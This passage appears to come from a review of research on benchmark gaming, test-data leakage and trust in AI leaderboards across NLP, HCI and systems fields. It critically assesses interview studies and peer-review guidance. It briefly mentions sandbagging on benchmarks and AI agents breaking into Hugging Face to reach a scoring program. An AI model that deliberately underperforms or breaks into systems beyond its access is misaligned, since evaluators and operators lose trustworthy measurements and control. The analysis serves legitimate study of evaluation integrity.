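A smaller study by Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Between Rigor and Reality*, came closer to the subject of contamination, although they told participants that they were not focusing on it. They interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output such as hate speech or misinformation. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026, when four of the five worked in industry. Li and colleagues wanted to know how these tests age as the meaning of "harmful"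 changes.

Participants brought up leaked test data anyway, along with Goodhart's law and saturation, which is when nearly every model scores so well that a test can no longer distinguish between them. They saw these as more immediate worries than changes in meaning. One thought a test question was valid only until somebody shared it, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published.

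This is limited evidence that people who build tests worry about leakage. It came up even though the interviewers had tried to set it aside, but they may have reminded participants of it by naming contamination in order to exclude it. Li and colleagues also attribute the comments on leakage to one participant and those on Goodhart's law to another, while three of the five participants mentioned saturation.

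The participants' own habits may be better evidence of how much they trust benchmarks. Those in industry relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), usage records and user feedback for their companies' safety evaluations, rather than published benchmarks. One participant thought companies often developed and publicised safety benchmarks as part of public relations campaigns. Another feared that such benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety, but her reason was that she had often found the tests to be poor, not that anyone had gamed them.

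Only the developer with the expiry dates regularly updated his benchmark. The other four knew about a threat to their benchmarks' validity but had left them unchanged since publication and had no plans to revise them. They cited the cost and the lack of incentive, and one did not know whether anybody was using his test.

### The place of gaming in published criticism

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. Almost 55% had appeared in 2023 or later, though this may partly reflect the growth of AI research as a whole. The reviewers started from well-cited critical papers and followed their references and later citations. They generally left out papers that criticised old benchmarks only to introduce a new one. Because they searched specifically for criticism, their collection shows what critics complain about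 but not how many researchers agree with them.

The reviewers sorted the complaints into nine groups:

- poor collection, labelling and documentation of test data
- weak construct validity
- neglect of the social setting in which people use a model
- narrow coverage, mostly of English text
- commercial and competitive pressure
- rigging and gaming
- uncritical adoption of tests because they are popular
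- tests that models outgrow
- risks that nobody has thought to test for

Gaming is sixth on the list, but the order is not a ranking, and Eriksson and colleagues did not count how many papers made each complaint. Their references give a rough idea of how common each complaint is. The part on gaming cites 18 works, compared with 26 for test data and ten for construct validity. These numbers depend on what the reviewers chose to discuss, so they show only that gaming is an established complaint.

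More than half of those 18 works appear in the discussion of contamination, which Eriksson and colleagues describe as either intentional or unintentional. They give less space to clearly deliberate conduct, such as widely sharing recipes online for scoring well on particular benchmarks, or sandbagging, which means deliberately lowering a score. When published critics discuss compromised tests rather than badly designed ones, they, like the people interviewed, focus mostly on leaked questions and seldom on proven cheating.

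Eriksson and colleagues say one reason gaming can continue is that developers seldom publish enough for anyone else to repeat their tests. This might also explain why proof of gaming is rare. They cite an analysis of 24 prominent language model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for replicating the results.

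## What did NLP, HCI and systems/privacy researchers say in interviews?

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models and how far they trust leaderboards. Three worked in NLP, two in human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers), two in systems or privacy research, and one in an interdisciplinary area that the paper leaves unnamed to protect the participant's identity. The study is very small, but the larger surveys do not compare subfields.

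Seven of the eight researchers, including at least one in each subfield, recognised that developers can game a fixed benchmark. The subfields differed in how well researchers knew leaderboards and whether anyone expected them to care about rankings. All three NLP researchers said reviewers want comparisons with the state of the art, and nobody else reported such pressure.

### Eight interviews and one analyst

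Five participants were PhD students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student. None were professors or industry scientists. Pouya Sadeghi, the first author, recruited them through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and through referrals, and he already knew some of them professionally. They needed some familiarity with language models but not with leaderboards.

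Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Sadeghi showed participants a visual comparison of arena and static leaderboards, which gave people who had never used either something to discuss. He asked everyone the same 19 questions, such as how they had last chosen a model, and added follow-ups where he thought they would help.

The project began in a university course in early 2025 and the paper appeared in May 2026, so the interviews took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The quotations suggest that when participants talked about gaming, they were thinking of companies rather than agents searching for a scoring program.

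Sadeghi coded the interviews alone, using reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher reads the transcripts closely, labels passages with short codes, and then builds broader themes from the codes. He ended up with 210 coded passages, 71 different codes and six themes.

A single coder is normal for this method. Its developers, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, do not believe there is one accurate way to code an interview. Their reasoning, given in the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis*, is that agreement between two coders may only show that they were trained to code alike. Coding "inescapably bears the mark of the researcher(s)", and here the researcher was an NLP student who regularly used leaderboards in his work. He disclosed this and kept notes to challenge his assumptions.

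The study fits the method less well in other respects. Sadeghi sent participants a summary of their interviews so that they could correct errors or withdraw quotations. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, reject asking participants to validate an analysis, because doing so assumes an outside standard of accuracy. The check is still useful to readers who mainly want to know whether the quotations are fair.

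Sadeghi and colleagues also write that the last two interviews produced few new codes, which they take as a sign of approaching saturation, the point at which more interviews would add little. Clarke and Braun, in *To saturate or not to saturate*, consider saturation inconsistent with reflexive thematic analysis. Also, with only two people each from HCI and systems/privacy, a third from either field could easily have said something different.

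The counts need the most care, because "7 of 8" means that one analyst attached a certain label to something in seven interviews, not that seven people chose the same answer in a survey. *Sheep fatigue during transport*, which applies the same method to a very different subject, omits such counts on the principle that frequency does not equal importance. Sadeghi and colleagues include them, and without them there would be little to compare between subfields.

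### What the eight reported

| What participants reported | Researchers | Subfields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can game static benchmarks | 7 of 8 | All four |
| People can manipulate arena votes | 5 of 8 | More than one |
| Little or no earlier knowledge of leaderboards | 5 of 8 | Mostly HCI and systems/privacy, including both systems/privacy researchers |
| Pressure to compare with the SOTA | 3 of 8 | All three NLP researchers, nobody else |
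| Preference for arena over static leaderboards | 8 of 8 | All four |
| Wish for information on cost | 7 of 8 | All four |
| Choosing models mainly on peers' advice | 7 of 8 | At least three |

All but one participant mentioned benchmark gaming, so at least two of the three NLP researchers, one of the two HCI researchers and one of the two systems/privacy researchers recognised it. Five participants hardly knew leaderboards. HCI and systems/privacy had only four participants between them, so at least one of those five worked in NLP or the unnamed area.

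Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. According to the text, all eight participants were sceptical of leaderboards and thought there was no single best model, but the paper's chart of codes gives six for each. The number who relied on their own trial and error is seven in the text and four in the chart. Perhaps the text describes broad themes and the chart narrower codes. Either way, a count in this study can change by two or three people depending on how strictly one reads the transcripts, so the difference between the seven who recognised benchmark gaming and the five who recognised vote manipulation may mean nothing.

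The unanimous preference for arenas is a weaker result than it looks in the table. Interviewers used a set question to have participants compare the two kinds of leaderboard, then asked which they trusted more. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so they were probably judging the idea of an arena more than any experience of using one.

Their reasons also had little to do with resistance to gaming. Participants liked that arena questions come from real users, and some found static scores hard to interpret. "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%," one said. Everyone preferred arenas, including the five people who recognised that votes can be manipulated. Those five may have thought vote manipulation less serious than benchmark gaming, or simply preferred a ranking they could understand.

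### Recognising gaming without knowing leaderboards

Seven of the eight interviewees recognised benchmark gaming, and five had little or no earlier knowledge of leaderboards, so at least four were in both groups.

Someone who has barely heard of leaderboards has probably not followed the disputes over SWE-bench or Arena, but anyone who has sat an exam can work out that people will prepare for a fixed set of questions. As one participant said, "fixed leaderboards can be learned". Someone can therefore be "aware" of gaming in the sense of having a good reason to expect it, without knowing whether or how often it happens. Sadeghi and colleagues mention only one participant who referred to a specific case, the Llama 4 episode on Arena.

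Some of the awareness also came from the interview itself. After the question comparing arenas with static leaderboards, the guide includes a follow-up question about whether the participant is aware of concerns about vote manipulation. A participant who answers "yes" may have known about it for years or may only find it plausible. Sadeghi used follow-ups selectively and may not have asked everyone this one, so the other three participants may also have been aware of the problem.

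Later in the interview, the interviewer asked everybody whether they knew that small changes to benchmark data or ranking algorithms can reverse the order of models. He briefly explained the research to those who did not, and asked whether it changed their view. Any scepticism they expressed after that was partly a response to his explanation.

The figure for static benchmarks is less exposed to this problem because the interview guide has no question about whether developers train for a test or tune models to it. A participant who brought that up went beyond the wording of the question, although talk of manipulated votes and fragile rankings could easily have prompted the thought.

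Even if all the answers had been spontaneous, eight people would be too few to estimate precisely how many researchers recognise these practices. If the eight were a random sample of computer science researchers, the 7 who recognised benchmark gaming would give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 99.7% for the share of all such researchers who do. For the 5 who recognised vote manipulation, the interval would be about 24% to 91%.

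The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats each person as an independent draw from the whole population, and the sample was not random. Referrals tend to bring in people who know each other, talk about the same news and perhaps share a supervisor, so eight such people can provide less information than eight strangers. People who agree to talk about leaderboards for half an hour may also be more critical of them than those who decline. Correcting for this would require knowing who was left out.

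The calculation also assumes that "recognises benchmark gaming" had a fixed meaning before the interviews began, but Sadeghi formed his codes afterwards, from what people had said. A looser code might have included the eighth person, while one that required participants to name an actual case might have included only the person who mentioned Llama 4.

### Pragmatic scepticism

Sadeghi and colleagues call their central finding pragmatic scepticism, which means distrusting leaderboard rankings while still using them as a rough guide. One participant described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space". In statistics, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence.

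In practice this might mean taking the top ten models from a list of a hundred, trying them on 50 examples from one's own project and keeping the cheapest that does the job. Gaming that lifts a model from fourth place to first makes no difference to someone who works like this, because both places are on the shortlist, but a lift from fifteenth to eighth could waste an afternoon and push a better candidate off the shortlist. Using a source this way is not very paradoxical, despite the paper's title, and people treat restaurant reviews similarly.

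It is uncertain how many of the eight did this. The text says that all of them distrusted leaderboards and continued to use them. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that five had little or no earlier knowledge of leaderboards, including an HCI researcher who said of model rankings, "I've never checked it". The chart of codes lists only three people who used leaderboards to narrow down their options. For the others, pragmatic scepticism may describe how they thought they would treat a leaderboard once Sadeghi had shown them one.

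The study gives fairly good evidence that pragmatic scepticism exists among researchers who use leaderboards, but very little evidence of how common it is among researchers in general. Several of these eight may be better described as sceptical non-users.

Most of the researchers chose models by asking other people, and seven named peer recommendations as their main method. One NLP researcher estimated that 90% of their own usage came from such recommendations. Sources included lab conversations, Twitter posts and particular experts. One systems researcher started using ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on among colleagues. An HCI researcher who needed a model for video analysis consulted the companies' technical documentation.

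Participants trusted peers most, independent evaluators less and the companies that make the models least. Some waited weeks or months to see whether others adopted a newly top-ranked model before trying it themselves. One NLP researcher described a cycle in which each new release first amazes everyone and then disappoints them.

Benchmark gaming can still affect researchers who rely on colleagues' recommendations. If a colleague chose a model because it topped a leaderboard, the recommendation is only as reliable as that ranking, and the researcher may not know it was based on one. The interviews do not show how often this happened. Waiting to hear about other people's experience should offer some protection, since a model that only does well on tests will tend to disappoint its early users.

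Many participants also tested models themselves, from quick trials in a coding tool to runs on a validation set (examples set aside for comparing options). They often settled on the first model that was good enough and reused it in later projects. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of 19 people who evaluate products built on language models, offers some support for such informal habits. It concludes that practitioners still rely on hands-on judgement because it captures things that metrics miss, not because they are waiting for better metrics. However, that study covered product teams, and researchers who have to defend their choice of model to reviewers may need more than a good impression.

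### The worries of the two systems/privacy researchers

The two systems/privacy researchers had known little about leaderboards, and one did not at first know what the benchmark columns meant. They still raised some of the most precise objections in the study.

One of them worried about contamination, while the other trusted the mathematics of the ranking algorithms but distrusted the benchmark data fed into them. Sadeghi and colleagues present both views as a distinctive kind of scepticism. The worry about contamination is hardly distinctive, because NLP researchers have written about it for years. The distinction between sound calculation and unsound data is more unusual, and it is useful because a leaderboard can add up its scores correctly and still be wrong if half the test questions have leaked.

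But people can trust the algorithm too much. Fleisig and colleagues simulated entering extra models to hurt a rival, a tactic that exploits the scoring method itself.

Only the systems/privacy researchers in the study asked how models hold up under deliberate attack, how quickly they respond, where they come from and how they are deployed. One argued for independent evaluation because companies have an incentive to report flattering results. One was concerned that the voters on an arena might over-represent certain regions or cultures, which would bias a ranking even if nobody gamed it.

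Two people are too few to show whether this comes from personal habit or from their training, since security researchers learn to ask how a system could fail or who might attack it. Gaming was also not their main subject, as most of the passages that Sadeghi coded in their interviews were about choosing a model and about information that leaderboards lack.

### Pressure in NLP, and none reported elsewhere

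The subfields differed most clearly in what they expect of published papers. One NLP researcher called it "a tradition" to compare one's methods with the state of the art, and another felt bound to use the same models as earlier papers. The HCI researchers reported no such expectation, and one said that HCI papers can use older models. The systems/privacy researchers said their fields judge work by theoretical guarantees, such as a proof that a method limits how much private information can leak.

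Sadeghi asked all eight participants whether they had ever felt pressure from reviewers, collaborators or the culture of their field to use or compare against a top-ranked model. Because he asked everyone this, unlike the follow-up about vote manipulation, the lack of reports of pressure outside NLP is more informative than if the topic had not been raised. The question was leading, but it was equally leading for everyone.

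If the three people who reported pressure were a random selection from the eight interviewed, the chance that they would be exactly the three NLP researchers would be 1 in 56, or 1.8%, because there are 56 ways to choose three people from eight.

Recruitment weakens this evidence, which would be respectable in a planned experiment with a random sample. If the NLP researchers came from neighbouring research groups, they may have submitted papers to the same conferences, heard the same stories about harsh reviews and picked up the same advice from supervisors. Their three reports would then be closer to one report about one academic circle. We can't infer from the calculation that another three NLP researchers would give the same answers, only that the pattern was unlikely to arise by shuffling these eight people.

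The number of codes is a further problem, because an analyst who looks for differences across 71 codes and four subfields will find some. If 20 of the codes had each applied to three people at random, the chance that at least one would match the three NLP researchers exactly would be 1 − (55/56)^20, or about 30%. This objection is weaker for publication pressure than for most other codes, because Sadeghi had planned the question before he heard any answers. But he still decided afterwards which answers counted as pressure, and he knew which subfield each person came from.

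Another interview study supports the NLP half of the contrast. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Participants thought benchmark improvements were the only NLP results that needed no further justification to reviewers. One said that the immediate goal of a typical paper was "to get another 2%". The sample included people at all career stages, and about a third worked in industry, so the complaint was not limited to students at one university. But the study included only NLP researchers, so it cannot show that researchers in other subfields feel less pressure.

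The evidence for a difference in familiarity with leaderboards is weaker. Five of the eight interviewees hardly knew them. If those five had been picked at random, both systems/privacy researchers would have been among them 36% of the time. Even if all four HCI and systems/privacy researchers were among the five, that would happen by chance about one time in 14. NLP researchers probably know leaderboards better, since many of them build the tests, but these interviews add little evidence for it.

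Sadeghi and colleagues go further and conclude that disciplinary culture, rather than individual attitudes, determines how much influence leaderboards have. With only one to three participants per discipline, the study can't support strong claims about disciplines, and its limitations section rules them out. What a person does with language models could matter as much as their discipline. The systems/privacy participants used the models as tools, whereas NLP researchers often study the models themselves. An NLP researcher who only needed a model to clean up data might care as little about rankings as an HCI researcher does.

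Pressure to compare with the best model is also different from pressure to game a benchmark. It can be a reasonable demand, since a new method that beats only obsolete models may not be worth much. One participant complained that reviewers sometimes asked why the researcher had not used a larger model, which was impossible on a university's computing budget. In the reported answers, no participant described anyone manipulating a score to satisfy a reviewer.

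### What they wanted leaderboards to show

The most popular request was for leaderboards to include cost, which seven of the eight wanted. One NLP researcher called it "the most important one". Cost matters to people on academic budgets, and five participants said it had guided their own choices.

The interview guide encouraged this answer by giving cost as an example in three follow-up questions, including those on what leaderboards fail to capture and what information participants would like to see. The question about information also gave confidence intervals and separate scores for different tasks as examples. Participants asked for both, and five wanted the separate scores. One suggested splitting mathematics, coding and multilingual ability, and another thought that even a category such as "vision" was too broad to be useful.

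Four participants wanted to know who votes on an arena leaderboard. That request may deserve more weight than its count suggests, because the interview guide's examples did not include voter demographics. Two people proposed combining human votes with benchmark scores. Others asked for rates of failure and invented facts, measures of environmental efficiency, or written reviews alongside the numbers. A systems researcher wanted a user manual explaining how to read a leaderboard.

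Few of these requests have much to do with gaming. Information about voters could help reveal whether they are unrepresentative or coordinated, and one participant raised conflicts of interest among the people who run leaderboards. But Sadeghi and colleagues report no request for checks on leaked questions or for disclosure of how many versions a company tried. Participants who knew that scores could be gamed mostly asked for information that would help them choose an affordable model suited to their task.

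## Why do NLP and HCI give leaderboard scores different weight?

An NLP paper often claims that a new method does a language task better than earlier methods, and a score on a shared test is direct evidence for that. An HCI paper is more likely to claim that a new kind of interface is useful, or that people behave in a certain way when they use it, and a benchmark score is weak evidence for either claim. This difference fits the interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues, in which only the NLP researchers reported pressure to compare their work with the state of the art.

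### How NLP came to rely on shared scores

In the 1960s the engineer John Pierce criticised machine translation and speech recognition so harshly that funding largely stopped. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, link the return of funding in the mid-1980s to Charles Wayne, an official at US government funding agencies who insisted on evaluation. Evaluation let funders measure progress from year to year, and they kept paying almost without a break for three decades.

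Some of these shared tests discouraged boasting. TREC, a long-running series of tests of search technology, requires participants to sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results explicitly. The organisers of one TREC track compared families of methods and found that neural language models beat other neural networks, which beat traditional methods. Other researchers can use that finding even if they don't care which team won.

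GLUE and similar benchmarks turned the comparison of models into a permanent public ranking. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) criticise such leaderboards in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, but credit them with encouraging people to build more accurate models.

### Two arguments against chasing the top score

Church and Kordoni define SOTA-chasing as publishing papers that report SOTA numbers but contribute little of lasting value. A record score that comes with a useful explanation doesn't count. SOTA-chasing also differs from benchmark gaming, because a paper can report an honest score and still contribute little. But if a paper's acceptance depends on its score, its authors have more to gain from inflating that score.

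They see three harms. First, competition distracts researchers from working out why methods succeed. Second, linguists and others who don't work this way stop feeling welcome at NLP conferences. Third, claims of superhuman performance raise expectations that the technology can't meet, which could lead to another collapse in funding. Nearly five years later, funding has not collapsed, so the first two harms are the better reasons for concern.

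Church and Kordoni blame NLP's focus on leaderboard scores on a lack of leadership and poor reviewing. Students need projects that will get them into the next conference, and without guidance from senior researchers they pick a benchmark and try to beat the record. Software then assigns their papers to reviewers who may know little about the topic, so authors need an argument that will persuade any reviewer, such as a higher score.

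The criticism of reviewing is aimed mainly at ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that major NLP conferences adopted from 2021. The problem predates that system, because Church and Kordoni quote a complaint about a 2019 reviewer whose main objection was that a paper did not beat the SOTA. They argue from experience and do not measure how reviewers behave. But overloaded reviewers plausibly take shortcuts, and the load has grown. Church and Kordoni counted about 3,000 submissions in November 2021. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record, and calls the situation a reviewing crisis.

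Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument would hold even if every score were honest and every reviewer an expert. They borrow the economic idea of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product. A better score improves a model's leaderboard rank only if it moves the model past a rival, and most leaderboards ignore what the model costs to run. Users may benefit from any gain in accuracy, and cost matters to them too.

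In their example, a very simple method scores 78% on a task, a small neural network 81% and the best large model 92%. A lightweight model that scores 85% could be what some users need, but it would not rank first, so the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it.

No single ranking can suit everyone, because users weigh accuracy against cost differently. Suppose the large model costs $10 per thousand documents and the light one $1, and a user values each model at its accuracy minus λ points for every dollar of cost. The large model is then worth 92 − 10λ and the light one 85 − λ. The light model is better for users whose λ is above 7/9, or about 0.78, and the large one is better for everyone else.

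Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore want leaderboards to require figures for size, speed and energy use, so that users can set their own weights and rerank the models. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not measure how many users end up with the wrong model. They acknowledge that developers had built more efficient models anyway because people wanted them. One of these, DistilBERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and kept 97% of its language understanding.

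### What NLP reviewers should do now

NLP's conference organisers have accepted much of this criticism. The *Reviewing Advice* for ACL 2021, that year's main NLP conference, admitted that some earlier reviewers had put too much emphasis on state-of-the-art performance. It told reviewers not to reject a paper just because its results fell short of the state of the art, or to accept one just because its results were better.

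ACL Rolling Review now lists 16 common but doubtful criticisms, along with problems that reviewers should look for in papers. Several entries bear on leaderboards and gaming:

| What a reviewer might notice | Guidance from ACL Rolling Review |
| --- | --- |
| Results do not beat the SOTA | Not an issue unless the authors claim the SOTA. Such a result is neither necessary nor sufficient for a contribution. |
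| The authors could have run another experiment | A reason to reject only if the paper's claim depends on it |
| No comparison with a closed model | Worth requesting only if it bears directly on the claim. Contamination can make the comparison meaningless. |
| A particular choice of models and benchmarks | The authors should explain it, and it should suit their claims. |
| The best result from an unknown number of trials | A problem to point out, including when the trials were of different prompts |
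| A claim that models "understand" language, based on a benchmark | A problem unless the authors show that the benchmark measures understanding |

The last two rows cover selective disclosure and construct validity. A reviewer who applied them to a company's launch page would have many objections.

It is harder to tell how far reviewers follow such advice. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) reports that authors flagged problems in 12.9% of about 12,600 reviews. The most common complaint, made about 678 reviews (5.4%), was that reviewers used shortcuts such as "not novel", "too simple" and "not SOTA". Authors therefore reported the SOTA shortcut in at most 5.4% of reviews, although some complaints may have been unjustified and other authors may not have bothered to complain.

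The pressure may be strong even if there are few complaints, because authors who expect the objection can run the comparison in advance or drop a project that is unlikely to reach the top, and then they have nothing to flag. Church and Kordoni doubted that more tutorials and rules would help. Training also has limits, since 13.4% of the reviewers who responded to the survey after ACL 2023 said they would probably never have time for it in any format.

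Another common shortcut is to ask for more work. In *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts label 500 passages from 2022 NLP reviews. Unjustified requests for extra experiments were the most common kind of lazy criticism, ahead of complaints about novelty and about language errors. GPT-4 had selected the passages as likely examples, so the results rank the shortcuts by frequency but don't show what share of reviews contain them. The labels are also uncertain, since annotator agreement reached a kappa of only 0.52 in the final round.

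Reviewers for ACL Rolling Review score soundness and excitement separately and also give an overall recommendation. They must justify a low soundness score in the text of the review. An excitement score reflects personal taste and needs no explicit reason, so a reviewer who finds a paper dull because it does not beat the SOTA can still give it a low excitement score without breaking a rule.

NLP also recognises many contributions that don't involve beating the SOTA. Rogers and colleagues used a list of 11 types, including new data, reproductions of earlier studies, surveys and theory. Most papers that try to improve on the SOTA fall under just one, the engineering experiment. But *Towards Reliable Paper Contributions Annotation in the ACL Rolling Review* (2026) reports substantial disagreement between authors and experts who labelled the contributions of the same papers. A reviewer might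 therefore still judge an analysis paper by whether it improves on the SOTA.

### How NLP researchers document gaming

NLP researchers have also tried to make inflated scores easier to notice. Gevers and colleagues drew up a 12-item checklist for people who build benchmarks and an eight-item checklist for people who test models on them. Researchers following the second checklist report whether they trained on the benchmark or used it during development, and they include the model's raw output and at least one test of statistical significance.

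They applied the builders' checklist to three popular benchmarks. SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, met six of the 12 items, and WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, met five. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, met six of the ten that were relevant to it. None of the three had encrypted test questions, although encryption would keep the questions out of automatically collected training data. A missed item does not prove that a benchmark is easy to game. For example, WinoGrande and ARC-AGI lack encryption, but at least part of each test set is hidden. The items on training and development rely on honest answers, so they are more likely to catch carelessness than cheating.

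*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database to which anyone can submit evidence about contamination. By June 2024 the database had 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 datasets. The report lists 432 cases of contamination, 317 of them involving test questions, and 144 checks that found none. (These figures add up to 576, so at least one is slightly wrong.) GLUE and MMLU were among the affected benchmarks.

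These numbers don't show how much contamination raised scores, or even how common it is. Any overlap above 0% counts as a case, and contributors chose what to examine and used methods that are hard to compare. GPT-3 had the most reported test sets, with 24, but its developers had checked their own training data and published what they found. A company that never checked, or that kept its results private, could have a cleaner record. The database is most useful for checking whether someone has already found a particular benchmark in a particular model's training data.

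Some NLP researchers think their colleagues are still too tolerant of leaderboards. Reiter's *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* responded to "The Leaderboard Illusion" by criticising academics for going along with leaderboards instead of demanding more meaningful evaluation. In a reply to a reader, Reiter offered the self-described cynical explanation that the NLP community wants numbers and doesn't really care whether they predict usefulness. That is too sweeping, since most survey respondents in the field saw too much focus on benchmarks, although researchers who dislike the practice can still reward it when they review papers.

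### What HCI reviewers want to see

HCI researchers increasingly build systems that use a language model as a component. Such systems featured in a little over a third of the papers at UIST 2025, a leading conference on user interfaces. For *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 authors of such papers about their experiences as authors and reviewers. They then drafted advice for the field and revised it with feedback from six researchers, each with at least 15 years' experience in HCI.

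Before language models, researchers could often support a systems paper with a study in which a small group tried a prototype. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees thought they now also needed a technical evaluation, which tests the model's output on a set of inputs using automatic measures or expert ratings. Some had learned this from a rejection. One said a technical comparison required for acceptance had cost about $20,000.

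In these evaluations, authors usually build a small dataset for their own system and use it to show that the system works reliably, rather than to beat a leaderboard record. Many reviewers wanted that reassurance because they distrusted the hype around AI and because a language model can respond unpredictably.

Interviewees found this scepticism uneven. Nearly all mentioned the label "LLM wrapper", always in connection with rejection or disparagement, but they disagreed about what it meant. One took it to mean any system that included a language model, while another took it to mean a system whose authors had not explained why they needed one. Some reviewers, however, seemed to favour papers simply for using a language model.

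Ten interviewees attributed some of the tension to a clash between HCI and more technical fields, especially machine learning and NLP. "HCI is not about making performance better," one said. Another remembered that the conference had accepted a paper with no new interaction design but a very extensive evaluation using standard metrics, and suspected it was a recycled NLP submission.

A senior industry researcher mostly welcomed the mixing of fields, because HCI reviewers are not always equipped to judge systems with unpredictable components. The researcher had invited machine learning experts to review such papers, but told them not to expect their own field's level of technical rigour.

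The fields also differ in what they want others to be able to reproduce. An interviewee with experience of NLP compared its progress to climbing a hill, where everyone needs exact models and settings to tell who is higher, and said HCI researchers try to create new hills. Many HCI researchers were satisfied if another team could recreate the interaction with a different model, even if the outputs differed. They wanted stricter standards in sensitive areas such as health.

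This is good evidence of what some HCI authors think reviewers want, but it doesn't show how reviewers treat papers in general. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part, and most interviewees were students. The researchers collected only five reviews and two rebuttals from other people, and added four sets of reviews of their own papers. Arawjo had also published a blog post that criticised "LLM wrapper" papers. The researchers disclose all this and describe the study as a first step.

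HCI reviewers had rigid expectations about evaluation long before language models. Felix Navarro and colleagues recount a 2008 complaint by Saul Greenberg and Bill Buxton that reviewers had come to expect usability studies whether or not they suited the research. One interviewee said reviewers now work through a "laundry list": an early study of users' needs, a technical evaluation and a comparative usability study. HCI authors may face less pressure to top a leaderboard, but still face pressure to supply a standard kind of evidence.

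### Do user studies protect HCI from misleading results?

A user study offers some protection against benchmark gaming, because memorising a public test does not help a model answer a participant who brings a new problem. An inflated score also does little harm to a paper whose main contribution is a way of interacting with a computer. Felix Navarro and colleagues give the example of Textoshop, a system that applies ideas from image-editing software to text. The Textoshop paper reports no technical evaluation, and the design would still be interesting with a different model.

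But user studies can mislead in other ways. In the interviews, reviewers worried that authors chose flattering examples, and one imagined a demonstration that was the only success in a hundred attempts. These suspicions don't show that such selection is common. One interviewee gave firmer evidence that authors leave out failures, admitting that a small change to a prompt had disrupted a workshop and that the paper never mentioned it.

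Authors can also choose the problem to suit the model. One professor said that students now often start with a broad idea, try it in a chatbot and pick the task on which the model looks strongest. This is a sensible way to avoid building something that can't work. But if many teams do it and don't report the tasks they dropped, readers will get too favourable an impression of what models can do, much as they do when a company publishes only the benchmarks it won.

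Participants' enthusiasm can also bias their ratings. Felix Navarro and colleagues cite research on an AI placebo effect, in which people expect a system to help because they believe it uses AI. Participants may also try to please the researcher. Their ratings, like votes on an arena leaderboard, reflect what people liked, which may differ from what was correct.

Small studies also miss rare failures. If 12 people each use a system once and nothing goes wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If a technical evaluation finds no failures on 200 independent inputs, that limit falls to 1.5%. A demand for technical evaluation can therefore be reasonable even when the paper isn't about the model's performance, if its claims depend on the system being reliable.

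Outdated models are a problem for both fields. Most of the interviewed HCI authors preferred commercial models, which companies can change or withdraw without warning, so a later team might be unable to check whether a system worked as described. One interviewee was not worried about this because future models would probably be at least as capable. That reasoning is fair for a paper about an interface, but not for one that reports how often users spotted a particular model's mistakes, since a newer model may make different ones.

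User studies protect HCI fairly well against leaked test questions, but poorly against selective reporting. A study of HCI authors gives examples of omitted failures and of tasks chosen to suit the model, though it can't show how often either happens.

### One paper, two sets of reviewers

Imagine a team that builds a tool to read long letters from landlords and list what the tenant must do and by when. The letters are private, so the team uses a small model that can run on a housing charity's own computer and ranks about fortieth on an arena leaderboard. On a public benchmark of such letters, the model finds 81% of the deadlines without the team's new method and 88% with it. The best published system finds 93%.

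Suppose the team first writes an NLP paper that claims the method improves small models. A reviewer who objects only that 88% is less than 93% would be going against ACL Rolling Review's guidance, because the team never claimed the top score. It would be better to ask why the team chose this model, how many prompts it tried, and whether it tuned the 81% baseline as carefully. Even if the team has good answers, the paper might get a high score for soundness and a low one for excitement. If the team had instead claimed that small models now match large ones, the 93% would matter a great deal.

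For an HCI conference, the team would need a different main claim. It might design a screen that lets tenants tap a deadline to see the sentence it came from, and then watch 16 tenants use it. Reviewers would probably care little that the model ranked fortieth, especially since privacy is a good reason to choose it. They might ask why the tool needs a language model at all, or dismiss it as a wrapper. They should also ask about the 12% of deadlines the tool misses, since a tenant who trusts an incomplete list could lose their home.

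The amount of testing to expect depends on the claim. The study of HCI authors contrasts Textoshop with Rehearsal, a system that lets people practise handling conflict with a simulated opponent. Its developers tested the model separately because their claim depended on how well the simulation worked. A claim that the tenants' tool prevents missed deadlines would need similar evidence, while a claim about its screen design would need less.

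Now suppose the rival system's 93% came partly from leaked test letters, and it finds only 85% of deadlines in new ones. If the team's tool still finds 88%, it is three points better than the rival on new letters but appears five points worse in the NLP paper. The HCI study would be unaffected, because its participants never used the rival. But if the team had picked the rival for its high score, the tenants would have received a worse tool, and a study with 16 people might not have revealed it.

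## How do systems, security and privacy researchers treat evaluation failures?

Researchers who build operating systems and similar software call a misleading evaluation a "crime". Gernot Heiser, an operating systems researcher, uses the word in *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a web page first published in 2010. He does not claim that authors mean to mislead, and thinks incompetence is just as likely. But as a reviewer, he considers a paper with one of these faults "already most of the way into rejection territory".

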